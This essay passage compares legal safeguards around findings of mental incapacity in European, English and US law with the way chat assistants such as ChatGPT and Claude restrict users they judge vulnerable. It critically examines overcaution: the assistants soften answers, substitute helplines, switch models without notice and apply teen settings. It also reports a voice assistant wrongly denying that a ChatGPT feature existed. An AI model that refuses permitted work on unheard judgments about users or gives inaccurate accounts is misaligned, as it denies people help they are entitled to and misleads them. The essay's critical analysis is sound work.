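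In *Winterwerp v Netherlands* (1979), a mayor had ordered Frits Winterwerp's emergency admission to a psychiatric hospital, and Dutch courts had renewed his detention year after year. The European Court of Human Rights set three conditions for detaining someone for mental disorder. Except in an emergency, objective medical evidence must reliably show that the person has a mental disorder. The disorder must be serious enough to justify confinement. The confinement may last only as long as the disorder does.

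Winterwerp's detention met these conditions, but the Netherlands still lost the case. Nobody had told him about the court proceedings, and no judge had heard him or a representative before ordering his detention. Under Dutch law he had also automatically lost the right to manage his property when he entered hospital, without a hearing on whether he could manage it. The judges found this a separate violation, since evidence that he needed hospital care did not show whether he could handle money.

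In December 2004, a St Petersburg judge declared Pavel Shtukaturov legally incapable at his mother's request, after a ten-minute hearing that he knew nothing about. He came across the decision almost a year later among his mother's papers. His mother, now his guardian, had him admitted to a psychiatric hospital. The Russian courts refused to consider his appeal because he no longer had the legal capacity to bring one.

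In *Shtukaturov v Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that the Russian judge should at least have seen Shtukaturov before ruling on his capacity, because he was both an interested party and the main subject of the inquiry. The Court added that even a serious mental disorder cannot by itself justify removing all of a person's legal capacity. The Russian judge had a psychiatric report, but it could not replace Shtukaturov's own participation. The case also shows how a finding of incapacity can block the appeal that might correct it. English law avoids this problem by allowing people to apply to the Court of Protection even when others say they lack capacity.

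*HL v United Kingdom* (2004) applied these principles to ordinary English hospital practice. HL was an autistic man in his forties who could not speak. He had lived with paid carers for about three years when he became agitated at a day centre, and doctors took him to Bournewood Hospital. He did not resist, so they admitted him informally, without using the Mental Health Act. The hospital at first prevented his carers from visiting, in case he tried to go home with them. He stayed for several months. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the hospital had acted lawfully under the doctrine of necessity.

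The Strasbourg judges disagreed, though they did not doubt that the professionals had acted in good faith and in what they believed were HL's best interests. The hospital had taken full control of his liberty based on clinical assessments that its own staff made when they thought fit. There were no fixed rules about who could propose admission, for what reasons or for how long, and nobody had to represent him. The judges wrote that procedural safeguards exist to protect people against "misjudgments and professional lapses", which can happen even when staff mean well.

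These rulings bind states and concern confinement or the loss of legal status, so they do not directly govern a company whose assistant declines to write a business plan. The reasoning in *HL* still poses a problem for anyone who defends a restriction by arguing that the people who imposed it meant well.

### The Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards

Parliament responded to *HL* with the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards (DoLS), which took effect in 2009. A hospital or care home that needs to confine an adult who lacks capacity must request a standard authorisation, which in England comes from the local council. The council arranges six assessments and may grant the authorisation only if the person meets all six requirements.

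| Assessment | What the assessor decides |
|---|---|
| Age | Whether the person is 18 or over |
| Mental health | Whether the person has a mental disorder |
| Mental capacity | Whether the person lacks capacity to decide to stay there for the proposed care or treatment |
| Best interests | Whether the arrangements amount to a deprivation of liberty and, if so, whether they are in the person's best interests, necessary to prevent harm to the person and proportionate to that harm |
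| Eligibility | Whether the Mental Health Act should apply instead |
| No refusals | Whether the plan conflicts with the person's advance refusal of treatment or with a valid decision by an attorney or deputy |

At least two people must carry out the assessments, with a doctor doing the mental health assessment and someone else, usually a social worker, doing the best interests assessment. The best interests assessor must not be involved in the person's care, and no assessor may be a relative or have a financial interest in that care. If the council runs the home, the best interests assessor cannot be a council employee. These rules are stricter than the ordinary rules on capacity, which let a dentist assess his own patient before filling a tooth. They also make it more likely that someone independent will examine the treating team's view of the patient, although the assessors still depend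 on the home for much of their information.

The council has 21 days to complete the assessments, a limit that councils often miss. If the confinement cannot wait, the home can authorise itself for up to seven days, and the council can extend this once, by up to seven more. PH's home used this power the day after he arrived. Its urgent authorisation expired on 3 December 2010, but the council granted the standard authorisation only on 7 December and tried to backdate it. A standard authorisation lasts at most 12 months, after which the home must apply again. The best interests assessor can recommend a shorter period and conditions such as regular trips out.

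Every person under a standard authorisation must have a representative, who keeps in touch with and supports them. This is usually a relative or friend, but the council can pay someone to do it if nobody suitable is available. The representative can ask the council to review the authorisation, and can apply to the Court of Protection without permission. A husband who arranged the care home placement may be a poor choice, because he may not want to challenge it.

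An application under section 21A of the Act asks the court to decide whether the person meets the requirements, or whether the authorisation has the right length, purpose and conditions. The judge can change or end the authorisation, and can also decide wider questions about the person's capacity and care. The government pays for the person's lawyers regardless of income. PH rang the police several times from the home, asking them to "rescue" him. His solicitors applied in January 2011, a judge considered the case within two weeks, and Baker ruled at the end of June. PH lost, but an independent expert had examined him, and his doctors had to defend their opinion in front of his lawyers.

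### *Cheshire West* and the 2026 ruling

None of these safeguards applies unless the person is deprived of liberty within the meaning of Article 5. *A new era for detention in care* (Souresh and Cairns, 2026) sets out the three elements that the European Court of Human Rights requires: confinement in a restricted space for a material period, no valid consent, and some state responsibility. Courts have argued mainly about the first two.

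In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court considered three disabled people living in ordinary-looking community placements. Under the majority's "acid test", anyone who lacked capacity to agree to their arrangements was deprived of liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, even if they seemed happy. Lady Hale wrote that "a gilded cage is still a cage". The test meant that homes had to send far more people for assessment. Souresh and Cairns report 13,700 referrals under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards (DoLS) in the year before the ruling and 332,455 in 2023/24.

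The UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West* on 2 June 2026, in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*. Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to issue a code under which people without capacity could consent to confinement by expressing positive feelings about it. The justices could have ruled on consent alone, but Lord Sales and Lady Simler, who wrote the judgment, held that confinement and consent overlap, and re-examined the whole test.

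A multifactorial test that the European Court of Human Rights had used for decades replaced the acid test. An assessor starts from the person's concrete situation and considers the type, duration, effects and manner of the restrictions. No single factor is decisive. A restriction on movement differs from a deprivation of liberty only in degree or intensity. In a hard case, the assessor can ask how close the arrangements come to imprisonment in a cell.

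*The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) reports that the court regarded locking a care home's doors, to stop people who cannot look after themselves from wandering into the street, as a fairly limited restriction. Restrictions must be more severe to deprive someone of liberty in their own home if they want to live there. A protective purpose counts against finding a deprivation of liberty but is not decisive. The person's objection usually counts strongly in favour of finding one, and sedatives that could suppress an objection are also relevant.

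The court ruled that people without capacity can give valid consent, and that residents who understand their situation and have a realistic chance to object, but do not, may be consenting tacitly. The justices argued that it would be arbitrary to discount everyone's views because some people cannot express any, and that doing so would lead to intrusive assessments of people who are content.

Both courts claimed to treat disabled people equally. Lady Hale had reasoned that arrangements that would confine an able-bodied person also confine a disabled one. The 2026 court agreed that "liberty means the same for everyone", but took it to mean the physical freedom to go where one pleases. It held that people who are unconscious, or so profoundly disabled that they cannot conceive of leaving, lose no liberty when a door is locked. Lady Hale's approach fits people who would try to leave if they could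 form the wish, while the 2026 approach is easier to defend for an unconscious patient, whom the locked door does not prevent from doing anything.

### The charities' objection

Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society intervened to defend the old position. They pointed out that the justices were deciding without a real person's circumstances before them. They also argued that the Strasbourg cases accepting consent without capacity concerned people under general guardianship, whom nobody had assessed as unable to make the particular decision. They called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", Local Government Lawyer reported in *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. Their barrister, Oliver Lewis, told the International Bar Association in *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people*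 that staff may misunderstand people who do not use speech. Some residents may also be afraid to object to those they depend on.

People who fall outside DoLS lose the representative, visits from best interests assessors, and legal aid without a means test, according to *What is a deprivation of liberty* by the law firm Irwin Mitchell. This is the strongest part of the charities' case, because the care home usually makes the first decision about whether a resident seems content. If the home is wrong, its decision may mean that no outside assessor ever visits and notices the mistake. Under the acid test, staff only had to establish whether they supervised the person and would stop them leaving, which is easier to observe than contentment.

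The justices understood why the majority in *Cheshire West* had wanted regular reviews and an independent representative for everyone in this position, but did not think that this justified stretching the meaning of "deprivation of liberty". They also said that people in care have other protections, including external reviews. That argument is convincing for a resident who says plainly that she likes where she lives, but much weaker for someone who communicates by gesture, takes sedatives and sees few people except staff.

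In *The Discipline of Reasons*, Wells (2026) goes further than the charities and says the court arguably permitted a violation of Magna Carta, which forbids detention except by the law of the land. But this assumes that contented residents are detained, which the court denied. The ruling itself cannot be appealed to Strasbourg because, as Kelly and colleagues explain, the case did not decide any individual's rights, so there is no victim who could bring an appeal. A resident who loses a later case in the English courts could still try to take it there.

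The government's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), partly addresses the charities' concerns. It tells staff that compliance does not automatically mean consent. They should talk to family, read the notes, visit more than once if necessary, and watch for signs that the person is sedated, afraid or feels like a burden. If in doubt, they should refer the case to the council or the court. Officials still expect authorisations to fall significantly in the long term.

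### The first cases under the new test

Judge Burrows applied the ruling, usually abbreviated to AGNI, to a 25-year-old man called AR, who has a learning disability and autism and lives in a placement away from his parents. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) calls this the fullest attempt by a trial judge to apply the ruling up to early September. Burrows had been a junior barrister for the Official Solicitor in *Cheshire West*. He warned that comparing a placement with a prison cell could make highly restrictive regimes look harmless, because a placement has no bars on its windows and its staff use homely language.

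Burrows still held that AR was not confined. The decisive reason was that AR would need close supervision and control over his movements wherever he lived. This follows the Supreme Court's reasoning, but it has the uncomfortable result that the more supervision a person needs in any setting, the less likely that supervision is to bring in an outside assessor.

Judge Tindal heard the first reported case about someone already under a DoLS authorisation. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the 'necessary element' of coercion* (2026) describes how TW, a woman in a care home, had repeatedly objected to her placement. The council's senior best interests assessor, whom the judge considered extremely experienced, concluded without having been able to meet TW that she was no longer deprived of liberty. After a social worker gave evidence about TW's circumstances, the council stopped relying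 on the assessor's conclusion and took a neutral position. Tindal held that he had to decide the question himself on the evidence, not just check whether the council had acted reasonably.

He also arranged the decided cases along a spectrum. At one end is MIG, one of the three people in *Cheshire West*, a young woman who was happy in a foster placement. She is now a clear example of someone whose arrangements do not deprive her of liberty. At the other end are a person who objected to a secure placement far from his family and a teenager who strongly objected to a secure unit. The hard cases involve people who object now and then, or who neither clearly object nor clearly consent. For them the result may depend on how well somebody has got to know them.

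### Guardianship in the United States

American states deal with lasting incapacity mainly through guardianship. A relative, or sometimes a public agency, petitions a state court, which can appoint a guardian to make some or all of the adult's personal decisions. Many states call someone who manages the adult's money a "conservator". Each state has its own statute, so the safeguards vary.

The *Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act* (2017) is a model statute from the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by the states. Maine and Washington have adopted versions of it, but most states have kept their own laws. Under the model, someone must personally hand the adult the petition and a notice of the hearing that explains the adult's rights. A court visitor then interviews the adult in person and reports to the judge. States can choose to guarantee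 a lawyer to every adult who does not have one, or to provide one if the adult asks, the visitor recommends it or the judge sees a need. The lawyer must argue for what the adult wants, as far as the lawyer can reasonably find out. This makes the lawyer a more loyal advocate than an English litigation friend, who must also consider the adult's best interests.

A judge may hold the hearing without the adult only on clear and convincing evidence that the adult has repeatedly refused to attend after a full explanation, or has no practicable way to take part, even with help. Pavel Shtukaturov's ten-minute hearing would not have met any of these requirements.

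The petitioner must also prove the case to a higher standard than in England. The idea comes from *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a decision about detention in hospital. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him indefinitely to a state mental hospital. The state's highest court required only evidence that he more likely than not needed commitment. The US Supreme Court held that this standard was too low because it divides the risk of a mistake almost equally between the person and the state, although the person has much more to lose. But Chief Justice Burger also refused to require proof beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial, because psychiatric diagnosis is rarely so certain. He thought that continuing professional review, and the concern of family and friends, would give the hospital chances to correct a mistaken commitment. The Supreme Court set "clear and convincing"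 evidence as the minimum.

*Addington* concerned civil commitment, but the 2017 model law applies the same standard of proof to guardianship. The petitioner must show that the adult cannot meet essential needs for health, safety or self-care because they cannot take in information or make decisions, even with support, and that nothing less restrictive would meet those needs.

English judges have considered raising their standard of proof and declined. In *PH*, the Official Solicitor argued that a court should find incapacity only on "compelling" evidence. Baker rejected this because Parliament had written a detailed test, which he thought courts should apply as it stands. The lower English standard can be defended on the ground that a mistake does less harm, because an English finding covers one decision, while a full guardian in the United States may control most of an adult's personal life.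 This defence is weaker when the decision is where to live, since a mistake may leave someone like KK in a nursing home for the rest of her life.

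## What chat assistants do when they judge a user vulnerable

Someone facing an application to the Court of Protection or an American guardianship court normally learns what others think of their judgment and can respond. A chat assistant's assessment of a user can take effect in its next reply. The user may get a vaguer answer, a helpline number, a different model from the one they chose, or settings designed for teenagers. The assistant may end the chat, or the company behind it may close the account. In a few cases the company notifies the police or a contact the user has named.

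OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published accounts of how some of these measures work and how their models should treat adults in general.

### What the companies want from their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and stay safe, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) summarises the aim as giving users as much help and freedom as possible while limiting harm through sensible defaults. In 2025 OpenAI described one part of the document, "Stay in bounds", as a full account of the reasons a model should refuse a request. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists that edition's rules, which include trying to prevent imminent real-world harm, not encouraging self-harm and supporting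 users who discuss their mental health. OpenAI updated the Model Spec again in December 2025.

In *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly for the model itself to read, Anthropic asks Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". Anthropic does not want Claude to hedge everything or refuse whenever there is doubt. It also warns that a rule of always recommending professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic could backfire. A model that learned to follow this rule even when it did not help the person might come to care more about covering itself than about the person's needs.

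These passages favour writing the woman's business plan and adding a frank warning. But Anthropic also wants Claude to care about users' deeper interests, which someone could cite to justify refusing. The constitution leaves such conflicts largely to Claude's judgment, because Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules. Anthropic accepts that this makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate, and thinks rules make more sense where mistakes would have severe consequences. An English assessor has to show which part of a statutory test a person fails, but a user who disagrees with an assistant's general judgment has no comparable test to point to.

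Both companies acknowledge that their software lacks context. Anthropic gives models' "limited understanding of context" as one reason people must be able to oversee and correct them. Trained staff at OpenAI examine flagged accounts because automated systems may pick up worrying signals without fully grasping what the user meant. A model's judgement of a user has the same weakness, but in an ordinary chat the reply appears within seconds, before staff could review that judgement. The model also cannot phone the user's relatives or consult a colleague.

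### Softened answers

A softened answer can be the hardest restriction to notice. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to give what it calls safe completions. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the model tries to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, which may mean giving a partial or general answer. Unless the user is told that something has been left out, she may think the answer is complete and not look elsewhere.

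ChatGPT also considers what the user wrote earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that an ordinary-looking request can mean something very different after signs of distress. The model may then withhold details, try to calm the situation or suggest something safer. Someone who asks how high a bridge is would normally get a number, but someone who has just written about wanting to die might get a helpline instead. The request is the same, so the second reply restricts information because of a judgment about the user, though most people would probably want the assistant to make that judgment.

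ChatGPT can now carry some of this context from one chat to the next through OpenAI's "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. OpenAI says that it keeps the notes for a limited time, without giving the period, and uses them only for serious safety concerns, currently suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In more than 4,000 internal evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

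A clinical record follows a patient in a similar way, but patients know that their doctors keep notes, and their lawyers can question those notes in court. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement whether users can read a safety summary, correct it or find out that one exists. If a novelist discusses a character's suicide and the model records it as the novelist's own plan, the novelist could get guarded answers in a later chat without knowing why.

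The woman with the savings plan has not mentioned harming anyone, so a safety summary would probably not cover her. But in August 2025 OpenAI described a somewhat similar user, who had gone two nights without sleep, felt invincible and believed they could drive around the clock. At the time, ChatGPT might have treated this as play and explored the idea with curiosity. OpenAI planned to have it explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest before the person did anything. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October 2025 improved how ChatGPT's default model recognised and supported people in distress, after work with more than 170 mental health experts.

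Recommending rest is advice, so an assistant that refused to write the woman's business plan would go further than OpenAI's example.

### Helplines

If someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT directs them to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. On Claude.ai, Anthropic uses a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm. When it finds some, a banner offers the user helplines and a chat with a trained person. ThroughLine, an online crisis support organisation, supplies the list of services. Users may also be offered a digital safety plan, which Anthropic describes as a short personal plan for getting through moments when suicidal thoughts return.

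The banner can appear even when the system has not classified the user as being in danger, because under Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm the system also looks for fiction on these themes and for users who want to help somebody else. A banner beside a full answer is only advice, but it becomes part of a restriction if the assistant offers the helpline instead of an answer.

In early 2026, Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews media and technology for families, had testers show signs of crisis or self-harm in chats with Claude. Claude offered crisis resources and kept to them when the testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. Common Sense Media counted this as a strength, and it is one when the user is in real danger, since people in danger may deny it. The same persistence is a problem when the assistant has misunderstood the user. Patients who dispute a finding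 of incapacity can ask for an independent opinion, but a user who gets a helpline instead of an answer may only be able to push back.

Researchers put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini, 100 times each, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots Give Users 'Inconsistent' Info on Suicide, Study Finds* (2025). Gemini was less likely to answer directly, even when asked how many people in the United States die by suicide each year. ChatGPT was reluctant to suggest online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Because the questions were fixed, these results mostly reflect content rules rather than judgments about particular users. Such rules can still keep a student writing an essay from getting a public statistic. The findings apply to versions available before September 2025.

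### Switches to another model

In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which spends longer on a question before answering. The switch would happen whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) reports that, in the company's tests, reasoning models applied safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

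Users soon complained, and Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, responded that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", a much broader category than acute distress. He said that each switch applied to a single message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not notify users when it switched them to another model. It also described tests by a user called Lex, in which harmless emotional or personal messages often triggered a switch. Other users reported similar results, but one person's tests can't establish how often this happened across all users. Some users could see the switch afterwards. *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a complaint on OpenAI's community forum, describes replies labelled "GPT-5 used" in a chat where the writer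 had selected GPT-4o, an older model. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, users could not turn the switching off at the time.

The user lost her chosen model because of an inference about her state. OpenAI might not accept that this restricted her, since it considered the replacement model more helpful in these conversations. But a patient whose clinic quietly replaced her usual doctor with a more cautious one would have a reasonable complaint, even if the new doctor were better.

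OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the choice that many of these users were defending no longer exists. OpenAI's guide to its current models, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, says that ChatGPT may change models when a user reaches a usage limit and may refuse some high-risk requests about biology and cybersecurity. It does not mention emotional conversations, so a reader cannot tell from it whether a user's distress still affects which model answers.

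Anthropic tells users more about a switch that depends on the request. Automated checks on two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, can pass questions about hacking or certain areas of biology to another Claude model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice, and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it. Users can change back, report a mistake or turn off automatic switching. If they turn it off, a blocked request pauses the conversation.

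These are content rules, so the notice does not suggest that the user is unwell. A plain label with the model's name would not reveal anything about the user's state. A company has good reason to be tactful about explaining the switch, since telling a distressed person "we switched models because you seem distressed" could make things worse.

### Teen settings after age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. ChatGPT already applied extra protections to users who gave an age under 18 when they signed up. The new system estimates whether other accounts belong to minors, and it can override the date of birth a user gave.

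OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals used in the age estimate as the account's age, the times of day when the person is active, patterns of use and the person's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the person talks about. If the estimate is uncertain or there is too little information, the system applies the teen settings.

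An account in the teen settings still works, but ChatGPT reduces graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. OpenAI may also limit some features. An adult whose account moves into the teen settings receives an email and a message in ChatGPT inviting them to verify their age. They can also check their age category in ChatGPT's settings.

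An adult whom ChatGPT has mistakenly given teen settings can verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. It deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but never sees the selfie or the document. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the teen settings and stops predicting their age. Users can also email OpenAI to object to how it uses their data for age prediction.

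In January OpenAI promised that people it had wrongly classed as minors would "always" have a fast and simple way to confirm their age. According to its help page, however, adults whose accounts moved from adult to teen settings can verify their age at any time, while others have to check whether their account offers the option.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that ChatGPT had put more than a few adult subscribers in the teen settings. It suggested that late-night use, a new account or questions about subjects that interest teenagers could be enough to cause this, even for long-time subscribers. If so, the woman with the savings plan could lose some adult features partly because she wrote at 3 a.m. These reports show that the mistake happens, but OpenAI's announcement and help page give no error rate.

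Some of the people affected objected more to the age check than to the mistake. One wrote that the system was a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie. Nobody has to verify their age to keep using ChatGPT, but an adult who will not show their face or a document to Persona may have to keep the teen settings.

Age prediction reverses the burden of proof that English law applies to capacity. It also restricts people because of a category they seem to belong to, much like the status approach that Parliament rejected. OpenAI has a stronger case for this than it would for a general test of good judgment, because mistaking a child for an adult could expose the child to sexual role play, while most adults mistaken for children can correct the error in minutes. They can do so because a passport records their age,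 but no document would let the woman prove that she is thinking clearly.

### Trusted Contact

Trusted Contact is an optional ChatGPT feature through which OpenAI can alert a person of the user's choice to a possible risk of suicide. It started in May 2026 and is available to adults with personal accounts in most countries. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describe how it works:

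1. The user names one adult in the settings. ChatGPT sends that person an invitation, and the feature becomes active only if they accept within a week.
2. Automated systems monitor the user's conversations for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern.
3. If the systems flag a conversation, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to begin.
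4. Trained reviewers assess the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers see a possible serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. It says that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in. It contains no quotations from the chat.

The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw. OpenAI stresses that the feature is not an emergency service and that an alert may not reflect what the user is going through.

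Of all the measures in ChatGPT, this one comes closest to the human safeguards. The user agrees to it in advance, much as a patient might write a statement while well about what others should do if she falls ill. If the software flags her, she learns of it before human reviewers decide whether to send an alert, and the reviewers disclose little.

Neither account explains whether the user can reply to the reviewers, see their reasons or stop an alert while they are considering it. A careful assessor of capacity would ask a relative what had changed, but OpenAI does not describe its reviewers asking the contact anything. If the user is a crime writer, her contact could clear up the misunderstanding, but learns of it only from an alarming message.

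The feature also helps only people who know that it exists. In September 2026, the American public radio network NPR (2026) reported that it was hard to find. The reporter used ChatGPT but had never seen a mention of it, and neither had her editor or several other users. A colleague opened a new account and saw nothing about it while signing up. When they asked the voice assistant about it, the assistant first suggested that they might be thinking of another app, and acknowledged the feature only when the reporter insisted that it belonged to ChatGPT.

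An OpenAI spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice conversations. When users type messages that suggest suicidal thoughts and significant distress, ChatGPT "may" tell them about the feature. Raila said adoption was good but gave no figures. NPR estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, so the number who have named a contact matters.

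Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. People who had lived with suicidal thoughts told the psychologist Ursula Whiteside in focus groups that they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. If a user signs up during a crisis because ChatGPT suggested it, her agreement is worth less than a considered choice made beforehand, because her judgment is then most in doubt.

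Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, so they may be reluctant to name anyone. She thought the feature might help some people, but wanted research on its effects before believing it saves lives.

### Ended chats, closed accounts and the police

Parisi (2025), in *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude's Well-Being*, reported that Anthropic had given Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end abusive or harmful chats. Anthropic was unsure whether models have welfare that such chats could damage, but it introduced the ability as a precaution and expected models to use it only in rare, extreme cases. The trigger is the user's behavior, not a judgment that the user is vulnerable. An abusive user may still be vulnerable, however, because illness may be the reason for the abusive messages.

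OpenAI can close an account if it finds that somebody is using ChatGPT to plan or carry out violence. Automated systems look for signs of this in users' messages and behaviour. Trained staff then examine the flagged conversation, its context and any pattern over time. They may dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review or ban the user, and a ban can extend to the person's other accounts. OpenAI tells users that they have broken its rules, and they can appeal to OpenAI. Anthropic also has a page on warnings and appeals.

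Users can appeal a ban, which is mainly a response to conduct. OpenAI mentions no appeal in its account of softened answers, although a softened answer may rest on a much more doubtful inference about the user's state of mind. This may be because a ban is more severe, or because an appeal needs a definite decision to challenge and users may never recognize a vague reply as one.

The most serious step is a report to the police. In August 2025 OpenAI said its reviewers might refer a case to law enforcement if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to other people. At the time, it did not refer self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. By April 2026 its policy was to notify the police when conversations indicated an "imminent and credible" risk to others. Cases that suggest serious harm first go through a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and mental health and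 behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.

OpenAI keeps its criteria for referring users to the police flexible, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. This may catch threats that a checklist would miss, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to know what will lead to a report. A lack of fixed rules was one of the faults that the European Court of Human Rights found in HL's admission to hospital. HL was confined for months, whereas the police can look into a report and decide to do nothing. But OpenAI does not explain whether it tells users that it has reported them, or how someone could correct a mistaken report. The German technology site heise online asked whether OpenAI scans every conversation, but had no answer when it published *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* in 2025. It was also unclear which country's police would receive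 a report.

### Safeguards compared

Clinicians gain legal protection by taking reasonable steps, but an assistant usually doesn't need that protection when it declines to answer, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to make it check its judgment of the user. Companies do face legal claims for doing too little. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, claiming that a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, had failed to respond properly to his suicidal thoughts. Cases like this give companies good reason to take danger seriously, but they also make a needless restriction seem less risky than missing a real danger.

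The table compares each measure with the safeguards that surround a human finding of incapacity. "Record" means a record of the judgment about the user, since users can normally reread the chat. A question mark means the company's description of the measure leaves it unclear whether the safeguard exists, so it may exist without users knowing.

| Measure | Notice | Reasons | Record open to the user | Outside information | Human second look | Appeal | Outside review | Liability |
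|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softened or withheld answer (ChatGPT) | Depends on the reply | Depends on the reply | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Helpline banner (Claude) | Yes | General | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Model switch in emotional chats (ChatGPT, 2025) | If the user asks | General | ? | ? | ? | No way to opt out | ? | ? |
| Teen settings (ChatGPT) | Email and message | General list of signals | Age category only | Selfie or identity document | ? | Age check, if the account offers it | Persona, on age only | ? |
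| Ended chat (Claude) | Yes, the chat stops | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Closed account (ChatGPT) | Yes | That the user crossed a line | ? | ? | Yes | Yes, to OpenAI | ? | ? |
| Alert to a Trusted Contact (ChatGPT) | Yes, before the review | General | ? | ? | Yes | ? | ? | ? |
| Report to the police (ChatGPT) | ? | ? | ? | ? | Yes, with experts in hard cases | ? | ? | ? |

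## The view that there is no authority without fair procedure

The gaps in that table matter most to people who think that authority comes from fair procedure, and that procedure does more than catch mistakes. They argue that a finding of incapacity takes a decision away from the adult who owns it and gives it to somebody else, who needs a right to make it. They think this right comes from a fair process, not from being correct about the adult's state of mind. In a fair process, the decision-maker presumes that the adult has capacity, hears her, gives reasons, accepts the ruling of an independent judge and allows later review. An assistant that does none of this may be correct about the user, and it controls its own replies, but on this view it has no authority over her.

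### Why being correct is not enough

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid other people's actions through commands. He distinguishes it from brute power, which people can use rightly or wrongly, and from expertise. He calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer that someone is entitled to rule because they know best, and he answers, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

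Estlund writes mainly about governments, but he starts with medicine. He argues that it makes sense to defer to a good doctor, but that the doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent. Even a surgeon who is certain that an operation would save a patient's leg has no right to perform it if the patient has capacity and refuses.

A company could reply that its users consented by accepting its terms, but Estlund's discussion of John Locke suggests why this is weak. Locke thought that people consent to a government by enjoying its benefits. Estlund objects that people could then consent without realising it, which defeats the purpose of letting them choose whether to be under the authority. Few people who click through a chat assistant's terms realise that they might be agreeing to an assessment of their state of mind. Someone who sets up ChatGPT's Trusted Contact knows what she has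 agreed to, so that feature has a better claim to rest on consent.

Estlund rejects rule by experts because reasonable people can doubt who the experts are. He argues that even if the pope knew God's will, it would not follow that a government may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. In his view, a justification for coercion has to be acceptable to everyone whose point of view qualifies. Some points of view don't qualify, including those of people who are "crazy or vicious".

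That exclusion causes trouble when the dispute is about somebody's mind. A company might say that the woman with the savings plan is manic, so her objection to being refused does not count. But the two sides disagree about whether illness has affected her judgment, so the company would be using its conclusion to dismiss her reply to it. The presumption of capacity in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* prevents this, because her objection counts until somebody proves that she cannot make the decision. This argument seems a firmer basis for the procedural view than the question about bosses, because it explains why somebody has to hear her before discounting what she says.

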